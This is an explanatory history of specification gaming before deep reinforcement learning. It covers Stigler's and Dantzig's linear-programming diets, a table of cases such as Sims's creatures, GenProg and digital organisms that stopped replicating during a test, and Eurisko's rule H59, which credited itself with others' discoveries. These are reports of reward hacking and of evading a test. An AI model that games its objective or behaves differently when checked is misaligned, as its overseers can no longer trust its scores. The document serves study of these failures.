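# Early observations of specification gaming in AI before deep reinforcement learning

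## What specification gaming means and which early cases are on record

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran a program called Eurisko at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. The program scored each rule by how useful it had been. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one rule rose almost to the top of the scale because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture.

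Researchers now call such an event specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Understanding a case requires distinguishing what the designer wanted, what the designer wrote down, and what the program found when it optimised the written version. An example from 2017, later than the cases treated here, shows all three. The designers of a simulated robot arm wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They wrote a reward based on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

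The stated objective is what the designer wrote down, which may differ from the intended objective, what the designer wanted. The difference can go unnoticed for years because it only matters once a search finds a solution that satisfies the stated objective but not the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution where a weaker one, given the same flawed specification, would have found something close to what the designer intended.

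A surprising solution need not be a case of gaming. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of expert play and helped to win the game, as its makers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The same difficulty arises in the early case of Eurisko, which also designed fleets for a wargame and won with them by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Whether the fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose intentions are used to judge them. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the program did that, but the people who wrote the rules had intended a different sort of contest.

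### Objectives, rewards and fitness functions

An objective function is the quantity that a program is set to maximise or minimise. It is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the designer cares about but cannot measure directly. For example, distance covered might stand in for walking well. A constraint is a condition that every permitted solution must meet. In the diet problem, a standard exercise in the branch of mathematics called linear programming, the objective function is the cost of the food, and the constraints are the minimum amounts of each nutrient.

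A constraint that nobody writes down does not limit an optimizer, even if it seems obvious to an expert. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer-designed lens system that met every formal specification and outperformed two published families of designs by a factor of two, but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

Reinforcement learning replaces the single calculation with trial and error over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, sets out the standard model. A program called an agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that does well in the long run. Nobody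 tells the agent which action would have been best. The paper describes the attraction of programming an agent by reward and punishment "without needing to specify how the task is to be achieved". This also creates loopholes, because the designer has ruled out only the methods that the reward happens to penalise.

The sum of rewards over time is the return. Most work discounts it, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for less than a reward now, and the agent maximises the expected value of

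$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t , \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today. It is easy to treat this as a technicality, but the discount factor is part of what the designer writes down. Kaelbling and colleagues drew a small environment with three possible opening moves in which the best move depends entirely on how one adds up the rewards. An agent with a horizon of five steps should take the first move, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 the second, and an agent that maximises its average reward the third. The rewards themselves are the same throughout.

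Learning is slow when rewards come only at the end of a task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Several of the 1990s cases arose from this practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of balancing a bicycle and riding it to a goal, and a shaping reward led the agent to ride in circles. Course slides from Brown University (2024) still use the bicycle to illustrate the pitfalls of shaping, along with a soccer robot for which the reward for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

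With these terms the idea of a bad proxy can be made exact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), compare a proxy reward with the true reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants. They call the proxy unhackable if an increase in expected proxy return can never decrease expected true return. Write $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected proxy return and true return of a policy $\pi$. The proxy is then hackable as soon as there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

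$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi).$$

This is a demanding standard, because one such pair is enough to fail it. It also describes the proxy rather than any event, so a reward can be hackable even if no agent ever finds the policy that exploits it.

Evolutionary algorithms instead keep a population of candidate solutions, copy them with random changes, and select which ones reproduce. In engineering work, selection follows a fitness function, a score that the researcher writes to express the goal. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the score for a legged robot might be the distance it covers before it falls, and the controllers that travel farthest become the parents of the next generation. Some experiments have no fitness function. Digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves fastest spread. Even then, the experimenter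 can have intentions for the population and write a test that fails to enforce them.

Eurisko fits neither description neatly. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, were objects that the program could create and alter, and each had a score between 0 and 1000 called Worth. Worth worked somewhat like a fitness function, since the program generally preferred heuristics with higher scores.

### A later name for older events

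None of the people who built these systems spoke of specification gaming or reward hacking. Both terms came later and are applied to Eurisko or to a simulated bicycle only in retrospect. Lenat called the self-crediting rule a "bug", in quotation marks, and wrote of the "finessing" of his evaluation mechanism; the tricks in the wargame were called "loopholes". Sixteen years later, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) likewise explained some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. Most of these researchers treated the problems as defects, repaired them and got on with their work. The modern terms group the defects together and suggest a common cause, which the researchers did not claim in their individual reports.

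Current usage also varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. For the early cases, it is enough to define reward hacking as specification gaming in which the objective is a reward signal.

It is more useful to distinguish cases by where the loophole lay. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. Lehman and colleagues had drawn much the same line for evolutionary computation, between badly specified fitness functions and "unintended debugging", in which a search exposes a fault in the simulator. The early work of Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures out of blocks, contains both. Some of his creatures scored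 well for speed on land by falling over instead of walking. Falling was physically valid, so preventing it would have taken a better fitness function. Some of his swimmers gained their speed from errors in the simulator's arithmetic, which had to be fixed in the simulator itself.

### The recorded cases

The main recorded cases date from the early 1980s to the early 2010s. Linear programming is a precursor from the middle of the twentieth century, since a correct solution to the equations could still be an absurd plan. The natural end point is the arrival of deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from reward. Dharna and colleagues date that era from 2015 and the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari video games.

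| Date | System | Stated objective | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 and 1982 | Eurisko's wargame fleets | Win battles within the rules and a fixed budget | Odd fleets exploited interactions among the rules and won two tournaments | Report of the time (Lenat) |
| By 1983 | Eurisko's self-crediting rule | A high Worth score | The rule listed itself as a discoverer of other rules' results | Report of the time (Lenat) |
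| 1994 | Sims's walking creatures | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies fell over | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| 1994 | Sims's swimming creatures | Speed through simulated water | Rapid twitching turned numerical errors into free energy | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| 1990s | Soccer robot | Goals, plus a reward for getting the ball | Reward for touching the ball outweighed the reward for goals | Second-hand (Brown University) |
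| 1997 | Aircraft-braking controller | Stop a landing aircraft with little mechanical stress | Huge forces overflowed the calculation and registered as zero | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| 1997 | Five-in-a-row player | Win games on an unbounded board | Very distant moves made opposing programs run out of memory | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| 1998 | Simulated bicycle | Balance and reach a goal, with shaping rewards | The agent rode in circles | Report of the time (Randløv and Alstrøm) |
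| Around 2000 | Digital organisms | Pass a test that removed faster-replicating mutants | Organisms evolved that stopped replicating during the test | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| Before 2005 | Characters in the video game NERO | Get past walls by going round them | Characters wiggled up and over the walls | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |
| Around 2010 | GenProg, a program that repairs software | Pass as many test cases as possible | A "repaired" sorting program always returned an empty list | Later recollection (Lehman and colleagues) |

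Seven of the eleven rows rely on a single collection published in 2018, in some cases more than twenty years after the event. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and printed 32 anecdotes with the contributors as co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. They explain that few such stories had been printed before because researchers usually fixed the fault and reran the experiment, and a journal article had no obvious place for the surprise. The stories spread by word of mouth instead, which Lehman and colleagues call "prone to error and outright loss".

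Such a recollection is decent evidence that an exploit occurred and of roughly how it worked, particularly where the mechanism is simple enough for a reader to check by thinking it through. It is weaker evidence for exact scores, or for what the researchers believed at the time. The collection also cannot show how common these events were, since the organisers chose the best stories and nobody counted the uneventful runs. The organisers remark that a mismatch between the intended and the actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This may well be right, but it is an expert impression.

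An account written soon after the event is fresh but not necessarily independent. Lenat described the fleets within two years of the first tournament, and the tournaments were public events with opponents and directors who could have contradicted him. The self-crediting rule had no outside witnesses, and the account of it comes from Lenat, who built the program. The people who designed the bicycle's reward also reported the result, but others can rebuild and run a simulated task of that kind. The soccer robot has the weakest support, because the Brown University slides present it as a pitfall that a designer might meet, not as a dated experiment.

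## Linear programming and the diets that satisfied the equations

The diet problem is to find the cheapest nutritionally adequate diet. It is a linear programme because its objective function and constraints use only sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers, so doubling the amount of a food doubles its cost and the calories and nutrients it supplies.

Suppose there are $n$ foods and $m$ nutrients. The variables are the amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of each food in the diet. Write $c_j$ for the price of one unit of food $j$, $a_{ij}$ for the amount of nutrient $i$ in that unit, and $b_i$ for the smallest acceptable intake of nutrient $i$. The problem is then to

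$$\text{minimise } \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} x_j \ge b_i \;\; (i = 1, \dots, m), \qquad x_j \ge 0 .$$

The first sum is the food bill, and each of the $m$ inequalities sets a minimum for one nutrient. Without the condition $x_j \ge 0$, a diet could include minus ten pounds of steak, which would lower the bill while cheap beans made up the lost protein. The formulation doesn't account for taste, variety or how much a stomach can hold.

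### Stigler's cheapest diet

The economist George Stigler worked on the diet problem before anyone had a general method for solving it. Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, took the retail prices of 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and nine dietary requirements from the National Research Council. He shortened the list by discarding foods that were worse in every respect than some mixture of others, then experimented with the rest. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, reprints Stigler's two diets, one at prewar prices and one at wartime prices.

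| Food | Pounds a year, August 1939 | Pounds a year, August 1944 | Yearly cost, 1939 | Yearly cost, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 | 535 | $13.33 | $34.53 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 | none | $16.80 | |
| Cabbage | 111 | 107 | $4.11 | $5.23 |
| Spinach | 23 | 13 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | none | $3.84 | |
| Pancake flour | none | 134 | | $13.08 |
| Liver | none | 25 | | $5.48 |
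| Total | | | $39.93 | $59.88 |

The 1939 diet comes to about a pound of flour and three quarters of a pound of dried beans a day, for eleven cents. Stigler did not expect anyone to eat it, and wrote that "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes his comparison with professional dieticians' low-cost diets, which cost two or three times as much. Stigler attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, and he thought it useful to calculate the cost of physical need separately from the cost of these. He also noted that a slightly larger budget would buy much more variety.

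In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a general procedure for solving linear programmes. To test it on a realistic problem, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used it to find an exact answer from Stigler's data. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) reports that nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators needed about 120 man-days to solve the system of nine equations in 77 unknowns. The cheapest diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists its contents as wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans. It was no more appetising than Stigler's diet, which had evaporated milk instead of liver.

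While Dantzig was collecting data for the test, he consulted a government home economist. She became hostile once she understood what he wanted, referred him to Stigler's article and sent him away. Dantzig traced her anger to a footnote in which Stigler remarked that public officials recommended much more expensive diets "for reasons best known to themselves", in Dantzig's paraphrase. She and Stigler disagreed about whether a diet that nobody would eat answered the question, though they could have agreed on every number in the calculation.

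### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to use a linear programme to choose his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy because people in their profession solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves".

Dantzig widened the choice to more than 500 foods and limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day. He was not interested in saving money and thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he changed the objective function to maximise the feeling of being full. Food tables do not list fullness, so he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water as a proxy. RAND's IBM 701 computer did the arithmetic.

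Dantzig's wife Anne found the first optimal diet weird but conceivable, until he told her that it also included 500 gallons of vinegar. He looked for a mistake and found that his data source listed vinegar as a very weak acid with a water content of zero. All of its weight therefore counted as filling, so he decided not to treat vinegar as a food.

The solution the next day included 200 bouillon cubes per day. Dantzig tried to work up to this by dissolving four in a cup of hot water for breakfast, but had to spit it out. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then set a limit of three cubes a day. He says this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began, but the article gives no evidence beyond his own account.

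The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran instead. He added an upper bound on bran. The next solution was almost the same, but replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, apparently because the two were nutritionally similar. He added no further constraint, because Anne had tired of the game. She took some good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

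Dantzig published this recollection nearly forty years after the events, in a light-hearted essay with a good deal of dialogue. There is little reason to doubt the outline, since he built the model himself and anyone can check that his objective would produce answers of this kind. The quantities are less certain. Five hundred gallons of vinegar would fit within the 1,500-calorie limit only if each gallon had no more than three calories. Either the data source also listed vinegar as having almost no calories, which Dantzig does not mention, or the number grew over decades of retelling.

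### Why linear optima look extreme

With only two foods, one can draw the problem on graph paper. Each axis measures the amount of one food, and each constraint is a straight line with permitted diets on one side of it. Together the lines bound a region with straight edges and corners. Diets of equal cost also lie on a straight line. One finds the cheapest diet by sliding that line towards lower cost for as long as it still touches the region. The line last touches the region at a corner, or occasionally along a whole edge with a corner at each end.

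The same holds for the 77 foods in Stigler's problem. If a linear programme of this kind has an optimum, it has one at a corner, where at least as many constraints hold exactly as there are foods. With 77 foods, at least 77 constraints must hold exactly. Only nine of the problem's constraints are nutritional, so at least 68 of those that hold exactly must be of the type $x_j = 0$, which means that the diet leaves out at least 68 foods. More generally, a corner diet contains no more foods than there are binding nutritional constraints, meaning requirements it meets exactly. A longer list of requirements therefore allows more foods, and Bassi (1976) noted that nutritionists had by then identified almost twice as many requirements as in 1945.

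Sources differ on how many foods are in the exact solution to Stigler's problem. Paul Smith's *The Diet Problem Revisited* (1961) gives ten, shortly after explaining that nine constraints allow at most nine. The five foods that Gass and Harris list are therefore more credible.

Dantzig's diet was more extreme than Stigler's because the calorie limit largely determined the solution. In an example with invented numbers, a dieter is allowed 1,500 calories a day, wants to eat as much food as possible by dry weight, and can choose among three foods in portions of 100 grams.

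| Food (invented figures) | Dry weight per portion | Calories per portion | Dry weight per calorie | Portions in 1,500 calories | Total dry weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 60 g | 250 | 0.24 g | 6 | 360 g |
| Apples | 15 g | 50 | 0.30 g | 30 | 450 g |
| Bran | 90 g | 200 | 0.45 g | 7.5 | 675 g |

An even split, with 500 calories from each food, yields 495 grams of dry weight. Moving a calorie from apples to bran adds 0.15 grams, and moving one from bread to bran adds 0.21. These gains never shrink, because the problem is linear, so the best diet is 750 grams of bran and nothing else. In symbols, let $f_j$ be the dry weight and $k_j$ the calories in a portion of food $j$, and let $K$ be the calorie limit. Then

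$$\sum_j f_j x_j = \sum_j \frac{f_j}{k_j}\, k_j x_j \;\le\; K \max_j \frac{f_j}{k_j},$$

and the diet reaches that maximum by spending every calorie on the food with the best ratio of dry weight to calories.

If the dieter, like Dantzig, limits bran to one portion, the bran supplies 200 calories. The remaining 1,300 all come from the food with the next-best ratio, which means 2.6 kilograms of apples and still no bread. A minimum for some vitamin might bring in another food, but one extra constraint can add only one food to a corner diet.

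The example also shows how a single wrong entry can determine the whole solution. If the table lists vinegar at 20 calories per 100-gram portion and, by mistake, no water, its dry weight is 100 grams and its ratio is 5, eleven times that of bran, so the best diet is 7.5 kilograms of vinegar. With the dry weight corrected to 5 grams, the ratio falls to 0.25 and vinegar drops out. A cook planning meals from a list of 500 foods might never use the faulty entry, but an optimiser compares all 500 ratios and takes the highest, so an error that greatly raises a food's ratio is very likely to put that food in the diet.

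Because optimal solutions lie at corners, a small change in the data can also replace one food with another. When milk and beans became more expensive during the war, both dropped out of Stigler's diet entirely, and flour rose to almost a pound and a half a day. Paul Smith, who minimised calories instead of cost, found an optimal diet of haddock, lettuce, turnip tops and wheat germ that supplied 349.06 calories a day. The second-best diet replaced the wheat germ with cabbage and supplied 349.28. The difference of about a fifth of a calorie is too small for a dieter to notice, but it determined whether the optimal diet contained wheat germ or cabbage.

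It also matters whether the objective is minimised or maximised. A cost-minimising diet contains only as much food as is needed to meet the requirements, whereas maximising increases the quantities until they reach a constraint. Paul Smith pointed out that maximising had no finite solution in his own problem, so people wishing to gain weight could do so "without bound" unless he added a constraint on capacity. Dantzig did have a calorie limit, but it did little to restrict foods that weighed a lot and contained little energy.

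### Wrong data, missing constraints and a poor proxy

Three faults can produce an absurd optimum. The data may be wrong, so that the solution is correct for foods that do not exist. A constraint may be missing, so that the program permits diets everyone involved would have ruled out if asked. Or the objective may be a poor proxy, so that the program optimises the wrong quantity even with accurate data and sensible limits. One can classify each of Dantzig's answers by asking which single repair would have fixed it most directly.

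The diet included vinegar because the data gave the wrong figure for its water content. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, but correcting the figure would have eliminated nearly all of its supposed ability to fill him up.

The diet could include 200 bouillon cubes because the linear program had no upper limit on salt. As the doctor's reply explains, the nutritional requirements left out this limit because they were written for people who would not eat that much salt anyway. The proxy was arguably also at fault, since salt is dry and heavy without being filling, but a limit on salt would have excluded this diet even with the objective unchanged.

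A missing constraint also explains the bran. Bran is bulky, so the objective's rating of it as filling was roughly right, but the model did not limit the amount to what a body can tolerate.

Molasses is the clearest failure of the proxy. Most of its dry weight is dissolved sugar, and measuring by dry weight treats that sugar as though it took up as much room in the stomach as the same weight of bran. A cap on molasses would have excluded that diet without making dry weight a better measure of fullness. The proxy has another weakness that affects all four answers. Dantzig's objective gave the second pound of a food the same credit as the first, although the two would not satisfy appetite equally.

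Dantzig did not sort his problems this way, and the assignments are a matter of judgement. They matter because some repairs last longer than others. A corrected table entry stays corrected, but a cap on one food removes that food's excess and shifts the calories to the food with the next-best ratio, as happened when molasses followed bran. A modeller who uses only caps therefore has to anticipate every food. A limit on total salt would have covered other salty foods as well as bouillon. In Dantzig's account, he never revised the objective, the only repair that could have made the optimal diet satisfying.

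### Palatability as a constraint

Later researchers mostly did what Dantzig had done, but more systematically. The economist Victor Smith published *Linear programming models for the determination of palatable human diets* in 1959 and a book on computed diets in 1963. Locks describes the book's models. The smallest had only nutritional constraints and produced a diet of six foods, including ham, potatoes and fresh milk, for a family of three. It cost 33.6 cents per person a day at 1955 prices in Lansing, Michigan. A second model added maximum amounts for some foods and required others to appear together, such as bread and butter. The largest required minimum quantities of 41 foods that at least 90 percent of families in a spending survey had eaten. Its diet contained 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents.

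Victor Smith inferred what people found palatable from what families already ate. This is a sensible proxy, and it made the diets recognisable. It also left less to the optimisation, because the constraints required much of the food in the largest diet.

He called the difference in cost between bare subsistence and a diet that people would accept the "Stigler gap". Locks set out to measure it with 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, at January 1976 prices. His subsistence diet had upper and lower limits on almost every nutrient, and no food could appear more than 90 times a month, or three times a day. It cost $15.55 a month and contained 20 foods. The cap on servings evidently did little to prevent a strange diet, since brown sugar and white sugar both reached the limit of 90, and the diet also included 89 servings of chocolate biscuits and 88 of vanilla wafers.

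For the second diet, Locks set a minimum number of meals between servings of the same food and added twelve conditions on the month's food. These included at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish, no more than four candy bars, and tartar sauce with every serving of fish. The cost rose to $34.51 a month, which put the Stigler gap at 63 cents a day, and the number of foods rose to 68. The project's nutritional consultants thought the diet was relatively good. But 56 of the 68 foods were at their upper limits. The optimiser still included as much of each cheap food as the rules allowed, so the variety came almost entirely from Locks's limits.

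Some researchers changed other parts of the model. In a later paper, *A Diet Model with Protein Quality Variable* (1974), Victor Smith gave up strict linearity for one constraint so that the model could choose the quantity and quality of protein together. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) replaces the least-cost objective, which it rejects as unsuited to most human dietetics because it leads to unpalatable diets.

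*Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) reviews the problem's history and computes new diets from updated prices and nutritional data. It also contains the best-known retrospective judgement of Stigler's model, which it says "faithfully describes the real-world situation but whose solution validity is close to zero". The first half of that judgement is generous, because the model faithfully describes only the relation between prices and nutrients. It omits much else that goes into a person's choice of food, and those omissions make its solution useless as a menu.

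The cost of a least-cost diet can still be useful even if nobody eats the diet. The first official US poverty line, in the 1960s, was three times the cost of a low-cost adequate diet, as the Conversable Economist post recounts. That calculation needed only a price and did not require anyone to follow the cheapest possible menu. International agencies now use least-cost diets to measure whether people can afford healthy food. Wallingford and Masters (2025) compare an updated version of Stigler's diet with what people in Ethiopia actually eat. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) describes the agencies' current method, a benchmark that the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted in 2022. It requires at least eleven items from six food groups, with a set number of calories from each group. These requirements rule out a diet of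 flour and beans, and the analyst only has to pick the cheapest items within each group, so the calculation no longer needs linear programming.

### Whether this counts as gaming

Dantzig's diets qualify as specification gaming because they scored as well on dry weight as any permitted diet could, but he could not have lived on them. The definition does not require a program that learns or acts. Stigler's equally odd diet does not qualify, because he wanted to know the lowest cost of meeting a list of requirements, and his answer was within 24 cents of it. The same five foods would be a failure if a canteen manager had asked for a menu.

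Linear programming can still reasonably be treated as a precursor. The equations fully determine the optimal value before anyone starts to compute, and any correct method will find it, whether an IBM 701 or nine clerks with desk calculators do the work. If a diet meets Stigler's nutritional requirements but is otherwise unsuitable, the fault lies in the formulation. The usual moral, that computers "will solve the problem as you have stated it", is therefore literally true here, but it is harder to maintain for a program that gets stuck, explores at random or changes its own rules.

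The strength of the search, which Krakovna and colleagues emphasise, also mattered little. Stigler had arrived at flour, cabbage and beans by trial and error before the simplex method existed. Dantzig caught his errors because he planned to follow the resulting diets himself, against Fulkerson's advice. He could correct the errors one at a time because the simplex method could not alter the food tables or the objective it was maximising.

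## How a Eurisko rule raised its own score

Unlike Dantzig's linear programme, Eurisko could change its own rules and data. Lenat built it that way because his previous program stopped making progress once its fixed rules no longer suited the concepts it was producing.

### Why Lenat built Eurisko

Eurisko's predecessor was AM (Automated Mathematician). Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes how the program started with 250 heuristics and 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, including its definition, known examples and Worth. Most slots were blank at first, and all AM did was choose a blank slot and try to fill it. This sometimes led it to define a new concept, which added more blank slots. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to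 look at extreme cases, such as the numbers with as few divisors as possible, which are essentially the primes.

AM had no theorem to prove or target to reach, so it needed another way to allocate computing time among concepts. Some of its heuristics estimated how interesting each concept was. These estimates took the place of an objective function, although nobody could have defined "interesting" exactly.

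In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist Johnson (1984) reports that AM's output declined after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, and it began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not work well on numbers. Adding a few new heuristics by hand raised the share of good concepts only slightly. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987), who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, adds that the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers ran only once because it could not use its own result as input. Lenat also supplied much of that result's meaning when he named it "Numbers".

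Lenat made heuristics another subject for Eurisko to explore. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the model of discovery behind the program. His earlier program, AM, gathered examples, looked for patterns in them, formed conjectures and defined new concepts. Eurisko added two rarer steps, making new heuristics from hindsight and changing how it represented knowledge.

Lenat took about six years to get a program to alter its own heuristics successfully. AM had stored each definition as a short program in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets tests whether something is a set and whether all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is a sensible concept too. Heuristics were much longer. The condition or the action of a single rule could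 fill more than a page, and alterations nearly always ruined it. Lenat eventually split each rule into dozens of small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and alterations began to produce rules that worked. This also made a working exploit more likely, because a program whose alterations nearly all fail will rarely produce a rule that does anything, wanted or unwanted.

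### Units, tasks and Worth

Eurisko stored everything it knew in units, which were records with named slots like AM's concepts. Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame that Eurisko later won. Some of its slots were these:

| Slot | Entry | What the slot records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Defensive weapon type, offensive weapon type, physical game object | The classes to which energy guns belong |
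| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19 | When that happened |

The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of data rather than about energy guns. Worth dropped to 100 because simulated battles showed that cheap armour made ships immune to the gun. MyWorth dropped to 400 because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between this gun and other weapons and found little.

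Lenat lists several things that MyWorth reflected, including how compact a unit was, how little computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful. When he describes the self-crediting rule, he refers only to its Worth. He does not give a formula for either MyWorth or Worth.

Each heuristic was also a unit, with its own score and a record of who had made it. Lenat saw no need to separate rules about mathematics or weapons from rules about other rules. A heuristic that recommended generalising any successful operation could therefore apply to another heuristic or to itself.

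Eurisko ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics that might help with the task. Each task had a priority and a list of reasons. After finishing a task, the program reviewed which rules had succeeded and how much time they had taken.

Logs of early runs show how the program recorded credit. In a log from 20 March 1981 that Lenat's (1981) program printed, the second task is to find examples of perfect squares. The task has a priority of 825, a reason (studying a concept requires data about it) and the note "CreditTo H7", which refers to the heuristic that proposed the task.

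A longer log from nine days later, in the online archive SAILDART (1981), contains some of the code behind such notes. A rule called H1 looked for operations that had produced a few valuable results and many worthless ones, and proposed searching for narrower versions of them. The action part of H1 included an instruction to write "CreditTo H1" on every task it proposed. H1 also set each task's priority to the average of its own Worth and the operation's Worth. It rated its conjectures similarly, using an average that included its own Worth.

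Even an ordinary rule could thus benefit from a high score in two ways. If these scores are simple averages, raising H1's Worth from 500 to 999 would add about 250 points to the priority of its tasks and about 125 to the Worth of its conjectures. A rule that had made good conjectures would then have its next one rated higher before anyone had tested it.

In the same log, Eurisko alters H1. One variant kept the instruction "CreditTo H1", so any tasks it proposed would have earned credit for its parent. In another, Eurisko replaced H1's name with a different variant's name in the formula for rating conjectures. The names used to assign credit were ordinary pieces of code, and a random change could put the wrong name there. There is no explanation in the log or in Lenat's paper of how the self-crediting rule arose, but it could plausibly have begun with an accident like this.

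### The rule called H59

The self-crediting rule was H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko made. Its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not tell why it scored so well by reading it, only by monitoring it as it ran. Eurisko gave credit to the discoverers of good conjectures, and H59 raised its score by adding its own name to them, although it had discovered nothing.

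An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that every rule starts with a Worth of 500, and that whenever a rule is listed as a discoverer of a conjecture, its Worth moves halfway towards the conjecture's Worth. H59 adds its name only to conjectures rated 800 or more.

| Conjecture | Its Worth | Actual discoverer | Discoverer's Worth afterwards | H59's Worth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
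| A | 900 | H3 | 700 | 700 |
| B | 300 | H8 | 400 | 700 |
| C | 860 | H8 | 630 | 780 |
| D | 200 | H3 | 450 | 780 |
| E | 940 | H12 | 720 | 860 |

After five conjectures H59 has the best score of the four rules. It shared in all three successes and avoided both failures, because it added its name only after the rating was known. Write $v$ for the Worth of a conjecture. Over a long run, the score of an honest rule in this ledger fluctuates around the average value of $v$ for its own conjectures, while H59's fluctuates around

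$$\mathbb{E}[\,v \mid v \ge 800\,],$$

the average over all conjectures that rate at least 800. No honest rule can beat that for long unless its typical conjecture is better than the typical success of the whole program.

The real formula must have worked differently. With averaging, H59 could reach 999 only if the conjectures it attached itself to had scores close to 1000. A formula that added points for each success, up to a ceiling, would have let it reach that score much more easily.

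Eurisko's scoring could recognise other kinds of bad rules. The program once replaced an AND with an OR in the condition of a heuristic called H12. The new version passed a preliminary test of relevance much more often, but it passed the full test no more often than before and saved no time. Eurisko deleted it and made several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each new rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two. The faulty version's poor record was accurate, whereas H59 had an excellent record because it was writing part of that record itself.

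Lenat wanted rules that led to good discoveries, and he used a score based partly on recorded discoveries as a proxy. H59 raised its score without contributing to any discovery. This account does not require the rule to have had a goal. Eurisko generated many variants of its rules and favoured those with high scores, and its scoring method gave H59 a high score. The rule did the same thing each time it ran and learned nothing, although Johnson wrote that it had, "in effect", learned how to cheat.

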